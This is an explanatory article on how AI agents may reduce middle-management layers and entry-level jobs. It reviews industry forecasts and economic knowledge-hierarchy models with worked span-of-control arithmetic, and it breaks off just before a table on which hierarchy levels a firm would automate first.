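# AI agents, the management structure of firms and entry-level jobs

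## What managers and junior staff do in a firm, and what AI agents may change

Most firms with more than a handful of employees are hierarchies. Front-line staff do the work that customers pay for, managers direct them, senior managers direct the managers, and one person heads the firm. New employees, including recent graduates, mostly start at the bottom. Since 2024, consultants and heads of AI companies have predicted that AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) will reduce the number of managers in the middle and junior staff at the bottom. A firm that hires fewer juniors has fewer people to manage, and some years later it has fewer people ready to become managers.

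### What managers do

Managers do several kinds of work. They assign tasks, deciding who does what, in which order and by when. They pass information up as reports, down as instructions, and across to other teams that need it. They handle cases that the usual procedure does not cover, such as a customer who wants terms nobody has offered before. They check work before it leaves the team. They motivate people through pay, promotion, encouragement and the occasional hard conversation. They also develop people, typically by giving someone a task slightly beyond what that person has done before and then going through the result together.

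The time managers spend on each of their tasks varies a great deal, and good figures are scarce. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, quotes Andy Williamson, head of ONLC Training, who estimates that mid-level managers spend about a third of their week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync. This is one executive's impression, but the case for replacing managers depends heavily on its being roughly right, because the tasks Goldman lists as within reach of AI agents are the ones that fill such meetings: gathering information, sending updates, scheduling and tracking progress. Goldman does not list motivating or developing people.

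### Spans, layers and flattening

The *span of control* is the number of people (or agents) who report directly to one manager. A *management layer* is one level of managers between the front-line staff and the head of the firm. *Flattening* is a reduction in the number of management layers, usually with wider spans.

A firm with 64 front-line staff and four direct reports per manager needs 16 team leaders and four department heads below the head of the firm, which makes 20 middle managers in two layers. If each manager can have eight direct reports, the firm needs only eight team leaders, who can all report to the head. It then has no department heads and 12 fewer middle managers, with the same number of front-line staff.

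| | Original firm | Span doubled | Half the front-line staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line staff | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Reports per team leader | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Team leaders | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Department heads | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle managers in all | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Management layers | 2 | 1 | 2 |

*Coordination cost*, the share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up, limits a manager's span, the number of people they supervise directly. A team leader who works 40 hours a week has at most ten hours for each of four subordinates, but only five for each of eight. Unless each subordinate then needs half as much time, some will get less than they need. Software that does the scheduling and reporting could, in principle, halve the time each one needs.

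The last column shows a different way for a firm to end up with fewer managers. The firm has stopped refilling junior posts, and its front line has shrunk by half. It also has ten fewer middle managers, although it is no flatter and software has not taken over any managerial work.

### What a junior job is for

A junior or entry-level worker is someone in a first or early position. Some studies identify juniors by age, often 22 to 25, and others by job title. These groups only partly overlap, since a 40-year-old career changer can be a trainee.

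Junior jobs get routine work done and train the people who do it. Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), gives the example of first-year lawyers who "cut their teeth on document review". The firm gets its documents read, and by reading them the lawyers learn to spot clauses that will cause trouble.

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people gain only through practice. *Codified knowledge* can be written down and taught, like the rules of evidence or the syntax of a programming language. New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Language models learn mostly from text, so they absorb codified knowledge most readily, which is one reason to expect them to compete with beginners before they compete with their managers.

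The training that junior staff get on the job is easy to lose because no firm buys it separately. At first a junior may cost more than their work is worth, once the firm counts *review*, the time senior staff spend checking and correcting that work. The firm accepts this because it expects the junior to improve, though the junior may then leave for a competitor. An agent that does the routine work cheaply removes the firm's immediate reason to hire and train juniors.

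### Assistants and agents

An AI assistant answers or advises, and a person does the rest. An agent receives a goal and works towards it through many steps. If a manager asks for a project update, an assistant drafts one from the notes the manager pastes in. An agent with the right access can read the project tracker, write to anyone whose work is late, book a meeting and send the update every Friday without being asked again.

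Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that economists had mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production, while developers had moved on to systems that form and carry out plans from a general instruction. Their examples, then a few months old, were OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser by typing and clicking, and Codex, which does multi-step software engineering. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. But Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that no job in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations had all of its tasks handled by Claude, the company's model, and that complex work still needed people to direct the systems and catch their errors (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head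 of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*).

Workers can also use the same AI system either to do a task in their place (*automating use*) or to help them do it (*complementary use*). Axios reported in May 2025 that, according to Anthropic's data, people mainly used AI models in the complementary way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected companies to shift towards automating use within a couple of years.

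### The two predictions

On 22 October 2024, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". The cut presumably applies only within those 20%. If they employ a typical number of middle managers, that comes to more than a tenth of all such posts. The forecast covers only cuts made using AI by the end of 2026, so ordinary cost-cutting does not count. Gartner's release gave no data or method for either number.

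Gartner expected AI to automate scheduling, reporting and performance monitoring, so that the remaining managers could each supervise more people. It also expected managers to be overwhelmed by the additional direct reports, and junior workers to lack development because "mentoring and learning pathways may become broken". In June 2026, Goldman still judged this flattening of management to be "far from mainstream".

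Axios reported on 28 May 2025 that Amodei had forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. "Wipe out" is Axios's paraphrase. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI "could displace" half of these jobs, and later wrote of their "being disrupted". Displacement and disruption differ, because a job can change greatly and still be done by a person. He added that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and that some critics had overlooked the one-to-five-year range.

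In the essay, Amodei also gives two reasons for singling out beginners. AI has been advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, and in coding it went from mediocre to strong to very strong. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law also call for similar general abilities, so if AI reaches all of them together, a graduate shut out of one cannot easily switch to another. To the objection that companies adopt technology slowly, Amodei replied that the one-to-five-year window already allows for this, since he expects AI to be technically capable of most jobs sooner.

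Amodei's emphasis has shifted since then. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Amodei's January essay used the same arithmetic to describe how farming adapted to machines, but he wrote there that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI going the same way. Even in May he warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, but this time gave no figure or deadline.

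Anthropic now considers a range of outcomes. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes government responses for unemployment of roughly 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level, and the company acknowledges that it does not know how much displacement to expect. In September 2026, its economists published three scenarios for the next four years, the mildest of them comparable to the arrival of the internet. They think the next year or two could show which one is under way, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

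The press has kept repeating the original warning. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) repeated it on 25 November. Five years from the first interview ends in May 2030, but a reader counting from Puri's headline would get November 2031. The original version is the better one to test because it gives numbers and a date. It warns of the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and 10–20% unemployment by May 2030 at the latest. If neither happened by then, the forecast would look badly calibrated but would not be strictly refuted, because it says only that they "could" happen.

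These shifts reflect a disagreement about how AI affects the value of expertise. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) distinguish two futures. In the first, demand for expertise moves, and the problem is getting people from old work to new. In the second, human expertise loses its economic value because machines become cheaper and more capable. Amodei's remarks in May fit the first, and his January essay fits the second.

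### Fewer managers, automated management, fewer beginners

Commentators often treat three changes as one, though each can happen without the others. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, describes flattening as fewer layers of oversight, the removal of junior or support roles, and growing reliance on AI for work that employees used to do.

A firm can choose to have fewer managers even if software doesn't take over their work. Nolan reports that Amazon is removing layers of management by raising the ratio of individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) to managers. The remaining staff may simply get less attention from managers.

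Software can also take over management tasks without replacing managers. Tristan Botelho of the Yale School of Management told Nolan that AI might reduce the number of managers by cutting coordination work, but he expected the role to change rather than disappear. A team leader who no longer compiles status reports might spend the time on coaching, without any change to the organisation chart.

Firms may end up with fewer jobs for new entrants but more management. Nick South of Boston Consulting Group expects agents to take execution-level jobs first, and expects the layer of people who direct the agents to be "bigger than it is today". If he is right, Amodei's forecast could come true and Gartner's fail. In the table's halved firm, by contrast, managers disappear only because the juniors did. A count of managers alone does little to distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to measure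 spans of control, layers and junior hiring in the same firms.

### Measuring exposure to AI

Few researchers can see inside firms, so many compare occupations by *AI exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or for which people are observed using it. They usually start from O*NET, the Labor Department catalogue that McCrory used, which breaks each occupation into tasks. For a theoretical score, human raters or a language model judge whether AI could help with each task, and the researchers add up the results. For an observed score, researchers look at logs of what people ask an AI system to do. Anthropic's researchers found that actual use was only a fraction of what the tools could perform, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks of equal weight, AI could speed up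 12 of them, and the logs show people using it for four. Its theoretical score is 0.6 and its observed score is 0.2. *Impact of AI on U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo that relies on Claude logs, sets the threshold for high exposure at 0.5. This occupation would fall in that paper's low group, but in the high group of a study that applied the same threshold to theoretical scores. Logs from one company's product also miss what people do with competing products. And unless researchers separate automating from complementary use, a high score could mean either that AI replaces workers or that it makes them more valuable.

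### Difference-in-differences

Once researchers have an exposed group, they need to know what would have happened to it without AI. *Difference-in-differences* estimates this from a group that AI has affected less. Say unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations rises from 6% to 9%, and among young workers in other occupations from 7% to 8%. The exposed group is up three points, but one of those points is common to both, presumably from the state of the economy. The estimate of AI's effect is the rest:

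(9 − 6) − (8 − 7) = 2 percentage points.

The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before AI, often with an *event study*, which measures the gap between them in each period.

The choice of comparison group matters because a slump in demand for all graduates, or a bad summer for all young people, could be mistaken for an effect of AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 with older graduates and with young people without a degree. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either group. They also did not fix in advance the date when AI began to matter, whereas the Apollo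 paper uses the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Studies that compare exposed with unexposed workers before and after ChatGPT's release can attribute to AI some of the drop in hiring that higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring had already caused. US interest rates rose steeply during 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and technology companies, many of whose staff work in highly exposed occupations, had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap.

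## How cheaper expertise changes the number of managers

Comparing workers exposed to AI with unexposed workers can show whether firms have cut managers, but not why a firm would need fewer of them. Economists study that question with models of what managers do. In one family of models, managers answer questions that front-line workers cannot. When AI makes answers cheaper in these models, the firm in some cases needs fewer managers to give them, but in others it ends up with more managers, at least for a while.

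### Workers ask, managers answer

A customer's complaint about a bill may come from a typing error or an obscure point of tax law, and nobody knows which until someone has looked at it. This can make it hard to match problems with people who can solve them. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that when such matching is costly, it makes sense for production workers to learn the most common or easiest problems and for specialised problem solvers to deal with the rest. Economists call this arrangement a *knowledge hierarchy*. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, illustrate it with a remark from 1924 by Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

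The span of control follows from a little arithmetic. Suppose each worker takes on one problem an hour. The worker solves a share x of these problems and passes the remaining share, 1 − x, to a manager. Each referral takes the manager h hours, whether or not the manager turns out to know the answer. One worker therefore uses up h(1 − x) hours of a manager's time every hour, and a manager who does nothing but answer referrals can serve this many workers:

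span = 1 / (h(1 − x))

Managers in this model only handle referrals, so the formula gives the widest possible span. Real managers also assign tasks, motivate workers and train them, so their spans will be narrower.

Each manager can support more workers if referrals become quicker (a lower h) or if workers can solve more problems on their own (a higher x). AI could do either, but the effects on jobs differ because firms choose how much knowledge to pay for. When asking for help becomes quicker, a firm can rely on workers who know less and ask more. Ide and Talamàs note that better communication technology always moves people out of problem solving and into routine work, since the best solvers can then support larger teams.

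*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys applications of the model, from wage inequality to offshoring. It reports that the empirical literature, then still young, had confirmed many of the model's main implications. That literature predates machines that could handle the problems that workers refer to managers.

### A firm with 8,000 workers

Suppose a firm has 8,000 front-line workers who solve 80% of their problems (x = 0.8), and each referral takes half an hour (h = 0.5). Each worker then needs six minutes of a manager's time per hour, so the span is 10. With the same span at every level, the firm has 800 first-level managers, 80 managers above them, eight above those, and a head. That makes 889 managers in four layers, including the head.

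Now suppose AI lets the workers solve 90% of their problems. Each worker then needs only three minutes of a manager's time an hour, so the span doubles to 20. The firm needs 400 first-level managers, 20 above them and a head, or 421 managers in three layers. A gain of ten percentage points in the share of problems that workers solve has removed more than half of the managers, because the span depends on the share they cannot solve, which has halved.

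The figure of 421 is correct only if the managers have also become more knowledgeable, because second-level managers handle only the problems that first-level managers could not solve. For spans of 10 throughout, first-level managers must pass on a tenth of the problems they receive, so 2% of all problems reach the second level. For spans of 20 throughout, they must pass on only a twentieth, so 0.5% reach it. If AI helps only the workers, 2% of problems still reach the second level, which still needs 80 managers (8,000 × 0.02 × 0.5). The firm then has 489 managers and keeps all four layers, with only the lowest layer of management halved.

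Someone also has to check what the workers produce with AI. If this review takes a first-level manager 0.05 hours per worker per hour (two hours in a 40-hour week), the span becomes 1 / (0.05 + 0.05), which is 10 again. Each hour, managers then spend three minutes per worker answering questions and three minutes checking work, instead of six minutes answering questions.

| | Before AI | AI helps workers and managers | AI helps workers only | AI helps workers only, with review |
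|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems a worker solves | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| First-level span | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| First-level managers | 800 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Second level | 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Third level | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Fourth level | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| All managers | 889 | 421 | 489 | 889 |

All of this holds the workers, their pay and the amount of work fixed. The models that follow let some of those change.

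### AI as a co-worker or as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, add AI to a model of a whole economy made up of knowledge hierarchies. In the model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone, from 0 to 1. Firms have at most two layers, *workers* who take on problems and *solvers* who help when workers get stuck. Without AI, the least knowledgeable people become workers and the most knowledgeable become solvers. More knowledgeable workers team up with more knowledgeable solvers, because a solver can support more workers when each one rarely needs help.

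In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI is a single system with a fixed level of knowledge, and any firm can run as many copies as it rents computing power for. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so some AI agents always end up working alone. Renting an agent therefore costs as much as the agent could earn by itself.

They then vary what the AI can do and how much knowledge it has. An *autonomous* AI can work on problems itself, as a co-worker, or answer workers' questions, as an adviser. A *non-autonomous* AI can only advise, because of technical limits or regulation. A *basic* AI has the knowledge of someone who would be a worker in the economy without AI, and an *advanced* AI has the knowledge of someone who would be a solver.

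A basic autonomous AI supplies cheap routine labour, which lowers workers' wages and raises the demand for solvers, so the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. The best solvers switch to supporting AI agents, which are now the most knowledgeable workers. The people who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before, and their productivity falls.

An advanced autonomous AI makes expert help cheap, which raises the demand for workers who can use that help. As a result, the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work. The least knowledgeable workers get their help from AI and solve more problems than they did with a human solver.

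The table gives the model's solution for the values that Ide and Talamàs use in their charts. A referral takes half as long as a task, people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems while the advanced AI can solve 85%. Wages are in units of output, where one solved problem is one unit.

| | No AI | Basic, autonomous | Basic, advice only | Advanced, autonomous | Advanced, advice only |
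|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 19% | 15% | 2% |
| Wage of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average wage | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

If solvers are counted as managers, a basic AI that works on its own nearly doubles the share of people in managerial jobs, and about 30% of the population supports AI agents. An advanced AI that can only advise nearly eliminates managerial jobs, because most people ask the AI their questions instead. Gartner's forecast of fewer middle managers fits the case of the advisory AI much better than that of the basic autonomous one, although the agents it describes are closer to autonomous co-workers.

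AI can also increase or decrease the number of direct reports a manager has, depending on how capable the agents are. Without AI, the most knowledgeable solver supports about 8.5 workers, each of whom can solve 76% of problems. With basic AI, the same solver supports about 3.5 agents, because each agent gets stuck more often than the workers did. With advanced AI, the solver supports about 13 agents.

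#### Who gains

A person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always loses from an autonomous AI, because agents are perfect substitutes for that person. Any gains go to the people with the most or the least knowledge. The most knowledgeable always gain, because they can apply their expertise to cheap agents. The least knowledgeable gain only if the AI knows enough. In the basic case above it does not, and the least knowledgeable person's wage falls by a quarter.

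The gain at the top depends on referrals being reasonably quick and on the AI falling short of the best people. In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs showed that AI can sometimes harm the most knowledgeable if referrals take long enough (at least 75% of the time of a task, when knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1). The most knowledgeable also lose if the AI can solve everything.

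An advice-only AI reverses the pattern. It cannot do routine work, so it does not compete with the least knowledgeable people for jobs. Some computing power stands idle, which drives its rental price to zero, so a worker advised by AI keeps all the output. The lowest wage in the table therefore equals the share of problems the AI can solve, 0.43 or 0.85. The most knowledgeable people do worse than with an autonomous AI, because the advice-only AI takes over some of their advising but none of their routine work.

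Total output is still higher with autonomy, because computing power that would otherwise stand idle works on problems of its own. Ide and Talamàs describe the choice as one between output and equality. However, the effect on the average wage depends on how advanced the AI is, as the last row of the table shows. With a basic AI, autonomy raises the average wage from 0.70 to 0.76. With an advanced AI, it lowers the average wage from 0.87 to 0.71, even though output rises, because the rent paid to owners of computing power rises by more than output does.

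#### How well this describes real firms

Ide and Talamàs offer two pieces of evidence about how AI shifts work, and call both anecdotal. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who work on mergers reported that AI had taken over document review and that junior lawyers had moved on to client work and legal analysis. This looks like the upward move that basic AI causes, though the survey predates today's agents by several years. Researchers who studied investment banks found that junior analysts were increasingly cut off from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors had once helped with. In the model, too, the best solvers switch from human workers to AI.

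Ide and Talamàs point out that AI served as an adviser in the experiments where novices gained most from it. Those results may therefore not carry over to agents that do the work themselves.

Whether an AI counts as basic or advanced also depends on the workforce. Where people know more or communicate more easily, a worker needs more knowledge to become a problem solver. The same system could therefore move people into problem solving in a rich country and into routine work in a poorer one.

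### When someone has to check the AI

An agent in this model either solves a problem or recognises that it cannot. Real systems also return wrong answers that look right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds such errors to a knowledge hierarchy with one layer of juniors and one of senior experts, in which a person must check everything the AI produces. The paper compares four ways of using AI. It can do some of the juniors' tasks, help juniors with tasks they could not otherwise do, answer juniors' questions in place of the seniors, or help seniors answer faster.

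#### AI that does juniors' tasks

In this case AI takes over the easiest share r of the tasks, and the juniors check the results. Let v be the time it takes to check one output, e the share of outputs that are wrong and f the time it takes to redo a wrong one, all relative to doing a task by hand. The junior time needed per task is then

(1 − r) + r(v + e × f)

so AI saves junior time only if v + e × f is below 1. If checking takes 0.4 of the time of a task, fixing an error takes 0.8 and 10% of outputs are wrong, every task that the firm hands to AI still costs 0.48 of the time it took before. Xu and colleagues also assume that v + f exceeds 1, which means that checking and redoing a wrong output takes longer than doing the task by hand from the start. Without that assumption the firm would always adopt AI, however often it went wrong.

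The firm also decides how knowledgeable its juniors should be. More knowledgeable juniors cost more, at a rising rate, but refer fewer problems to the seniors. Once AI does part of the work, the firm hires fewer juniors, and because it has fewer to pay, it hires more knowledgeable ones. Juniors must also know at least as much as the AI, because they can check only work that they could have done themselves.

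The next table applies the formulas to the wages and time requirements from the paper's illustration, with an error rate of 10%. It shows how many staff are needed for a workload that took 100 juniors before AI.

| Share of tasks that AI does | None | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 100 | 79 | 58 |
| Seniors | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Juniors per senior (span) | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Problems a junior can solve | 41% | 51% | 80% |

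Xu and colleagues find that the span of control first shrinks and then widens in all four uses of AI. They infer that demand for senior expertise may hold steady or even rise in the early stages, before firms eventually flatten, and they advise firms not to cut layers in advance. In the table, however, the number of seniors falls all the way. The span shows a tiny early dip only because the number of juniors falls slightly faster. In general, when AI does juniors' tasks, a given workload never needs more seniors than before, because more knowledgeable juniors refer fewer problems to them.

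#### AI that gives or speeds up advice

The three other uses of AI can give a firm more seniors. The number of juniors then stays the same for a given workload. Because help is cheaper, the firm saves money by hiring juniors who know less, and these juniors ask more questions.

In Xu and colleagues' model, the knowledge that a firm wants from its juniors is proportional to the time seniors spend on each referral. Suppose AI cuts that time by 10% at the firm with 8,000 workers, so that h falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The firm then hires workers who can solve 72% of problems instead of 80%. Referrals rise from 20% of problems to 28%, a 40% increase that outweighs the 10% saving on each. The firm therefore needs 1,008 first-level managers instead of 800, and the span drops from 10 to about 8.

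If its workers had solved only 30% of problems to begin with, they would now solve 27%. Referrals would rise only from 70% to 73%, and the cheaper referrals would more than offset that increase, so spans would widen. When AI helps juniors with their tasks or speeds up the seniors, spans narrow at first only if juniors could solve more than half of their problems before. When AI does juniors' tasks, spans narrow at first only if juniors could solve *fewer* than half. Xu and colleagues call the U-shape robust, but for these three uses their formulas produce the early narrowing only under these conditions.

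When AI answers juniors' questions in place of seniors, the number of seniors always jumps at the moment of adoption. In the paper's illustration, again with an error rate of 10%, the firm adopts AI once it can handle about 48% of the range of problems. The firm replaces juniors who can solve 65% of problems with juniors who can solve 31%, and has a senior check every answer the AI has guided. The number of seniors per 100 juniors rises from 28 to 48, and it does not return to 28 until the AI can handle about 96% of problems. At the moment of adoption, the firm only breaks even, because the savings on junior pay just cover the cost of the additional seniors.

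So the increase in seniors depends on the firm replacing its juniors with less knowledgeable ones. A firm that kept its current juniors would need fewer seniors as soon as the AI could answer questions that those juniors could not. Firms buy software quickly and change their staff slowly, so managers could well have less work at first and would get the additional questions when later cohorts of juniors joined.

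Xu and colleagues note that their results fit best where people can tell a right answer from a wrong one and mistakes are expensive, as in software engineering, legal services and financial analysis. They model a single firm with two layers, take wages as given and leave out learning, so juniors never become seniors.

#### A model without referrals

Managers' spans narrow because subordinates bring them questions, so spans do not narrow in a model that leaves those questions out. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) describes a firm as a tree of positions, in which the spans of the managers above determine the number of positions at each level. Each position goes to a person or an AI agent, whichever costs less after allowing for risk. Nobody in this firm refers hard problems upwards, so AI can only reduce the number of layers and widen spans, or leave both unchanged. The pressure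 to replace people can be greatest at the middle levels.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) limits flattening in another way, by assuming that each subordinate takes up at least some minimum amount of the manager's time, above zero.

### When people and machines know different things

All the models so far except the tree of positions rank everyone on one scale, so a senior can solve everything a junior can. AI systems fit badly on this scale because they are better than people at some things and worse at others. In *The Turing Valley* (2026), Ide and Talamàs replace the single scale with two kinds of knowledge, and solving a problem requires enough of both. The AI has more of one kind than people do and less of the other. AI agents try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve to a person.

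Ide and Talamàs also assume that a referral takes the person as long as a new problem would. If knowledge lay on a single scale, this would make the hierarchy pointless, because the agents would solve only problems the person could have solved anyway, and the person would spend just as long on each of the harder ones left over. With two kinds of knowledge, the agents also solve some problems the person would have failed at.

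In one numerical example, people and AI can both solve 10% of problems, only AI can solve 30%, only people can solve 20%, and neither can solve 40%. A person who works alone therefore succeeds 30% of the time. The AI fails on 60% of problems, so one person can handle the referrals from 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, agents. The person solves 20 of every 60 referred problems, so the success rate at the top of the hierarchy is 33%, slightly higher than when working alone. Because computing power is plentiful, the person's wage equals that success rate.

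When AI improves where people are stronger, the person's wage can rise or fall. Suppose that, out of every 100 problems, the AI learns to solve 5 of the 20 that only people could solve and 20 of the 40 that nobody could. The person now solves 15 of every 35 referrals, or 43%, and the wage rises even though fewer problems need a person. If the AI learned to solve 6 of the 20 and 10 of the 40 instead, the person would solve 14 of every 44 referrals, or 32%, and the wage would fall. In general, the wage rises if AI learns to solve a larger proportion of the problems that neither could solve than of the problems that only the person could solve. The span widens from 1.7 agents to 2.9 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, so it is impossible to tell from a wider span alone whether the person at the top has become more valuable.

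When AI improves in areas where people are stronger, the effect on wages depends on how well people and AI can combine what they know. If they can pool their knowledge perfectly, they can solve a problem that needs the strengths of both after a referral. Every problem the AI then learns to solve alone is one on which the person was useful, so the wage always falls. This kind of progress can raise wages only if people and AI combine their knowledge imperfectly.

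Ide and Talamàs point out a flaw in how researchers often measure what people contribute, by comparing the success rate of people working with AI to that of AI alone. In the first version of the example, the gap between those rates shrinks from 20 points to 15, even though an hour of the person's time becomes more valuable. The comparison doesn't account for the AI sending the person fewer hopeless cases.

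All people in *The Turing Valley* have the same skills, so it can't show how many layers of human managers remain. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), each person is strong in different areas, while copies of one AI model share the same strengths and gaps. A firm that combines people with different strengths has what the paper calls "mosaic intelligence", and such a team can out-compete an AI that is more competent than its members. This is a reason to keep several experts where the single-scale models would keep only the best one.

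### The amount of work

Xu and colleagues hold the firm's workload fixed, whereas Ide and Talamàs (2025) assume there are always more problems worth solving than people and machines can handle. In their model nobody is unemployed, and people who lose their place as solvers find work on the front line. They also consider the case where computing power becomes so abundant that work runs out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, but firms still have a hierarchy, in which the most knowledgeable people remain as managers and handle the problems that AI cannot solve.

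*Organizing Intelligence* falls between these two assumptions because its firms compete for a market they can saturate. As AI gets better at particular tasks, firms may first shrink because each manager can do more with AI agents. Beyond a certain size, they shrink again because fewer agents can meet all the demand. Smaller firms need fewer layers, but the number of managers in the economy also depends on how many firms there are. If many small firms replaced a few large ones, each could have fewer layers while the economy employed as many managers as before.

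## How far software can take over coordination and supervision

In knowledge-hierarchy models, managers only handle problems referred to them, so the models cannot show what happens when software takes over the rest of a manager's job: tracking work, relaying information, settling priorities, monitoring people and answering for the result. Much of that work looks easy to automate because it consists of moving information around, but some of it involves decisions that someone must later answer for, such as choosing between two projects that need the same engineers.

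### A ceiling on the span of control

Alex Farach of Microsoft models this split in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. Each subordinate takes up some of the manager's time. Part of that time is routine, and part goes on decisions that the firm cannot cheaply try out before committing itself. In Farach's example of a newsroom, software can write up the routine news, but whether to publish a disputed article remains the editor's decision. Software shrinks only the routine part, so the coordination cost per subordinate is

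c = f + (c0 − f) / (1 + γK)

c0 is the share of the manager's time that each subordinate takes up before AI, and f is the share that remains however much AI the firm uses. K is the amount of AI the firm devotes to coordination, and γ is how effectively that AI saves time. The span of control is 1/c.

Suppose c0 is 0.125 and f is 0.05. In a 40-hour week, each subordinate then takes five hours of the manager's time, including two hours of decisions that software cannot make, so the manager can supervise eight people. When γK reaches 3, the three hours of routine work fall to 45 minutes, and the span widens to about 14.5 people. No amount of AI can raise it above 1/0.05, or 20.

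| γK | Manager's hours per subordinate | Span | First-level managers for 8,000 workers | Span if f were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 11.4 | 700 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 14.5 | 550 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 455 | 88 |
| Without limit | 2.0 | 20 | 400 | Unlimited |

The span has a ceiling only because each additional subordinate brings more decisions. Some duties, such as writing the department's budget, take the same time whatever the size of the team. A manager who spent half the week on the budget would have half the span, but that span could still grow without limit if each subordinate took up less and less time.

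Farach assumes the size of f, stating that the floors are "imposed, not measured". If f were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the ceiling would be 100 people instead of 20. The nearest evidence that Farach cites is a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, in which AI models chose between ways forward in software and research projects. The models' accuracy was 62.3% when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. This suggests that some decisions are hard for AI, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much of a manager's week those decisions take. The gap in accuracy may not last either, since training improved the models' results.

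If managers must spend some minimum time on decisions for each subordinate, a firm can also lower that minimum by making decisions easier to reverse. When agents can build two versions of a product overnight, managers don't have to choose between them in advance. A firm can't try out a dismissal or a published accusation in this way. To find out whether the minimum exists, researchers could track the time managers spend on decisions per subordinate as a firm automates its routine work, and see whether it levels off.

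In Farach's model, managers' pay rises with the number of people they supervise. If AI helps the most skilled managers most, their spans widen and their pay rises first. The resulting inequality lasts only if managers' floors differ, because managers with the same floor eventually catch up. A manager with a floor of 0.025 ends up with a span of 40, twice that of a manager with a floor of 0.05, and earns about 1.6 times as much if workers receive 65% of a team's output, as in Farach's simulations.

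Inequality can also overshoot its long-run level if the managers with the lowest floors approach their ceilings fastest. In one simulation with 20 managers, the Gini coefficient of their pay (0 if all earn the same, close to 1 if one earns nearly everything) starts at 0, rises to 0.28 at a moderate level of AI and settles at 0.23. These results assume that the firm neither hires nor promotes managers and that each team's output is always split in the same proportions. In September 2026, Farach corrected a claim in an earlier version of the paper that a floor would leave its conclusions broadly unchanged.

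### Which positions a firm would replace first

Farach puts all managers on one level. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay consider a firm that always picks the cheaper of a person and an agent after allowing for risk, and ask where in its hierarchy it would replace people first. An agent's cost is its running cost plus a share of the system's development cost, and that share shrinks as more copies are used. The risks are errors, regulatory breaches and damage to the firm's reputation.

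People cost more at each higher level of the hierarchy, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that the cost of agents rises no faster. A firm therefore saves most by replacing the people at the top, but accountability and regulation make those positions the hardest to hand over. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the saving at each level by a feasibility score to get an index of how exposed that level is.

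Suppose a firm has three levels of managers. On the front line, a person costs 100 and an agent costs 50. Each level up costs 30% more for a person and 15% more for an agent. The table shows the index for two invented sets of feasibility scores.

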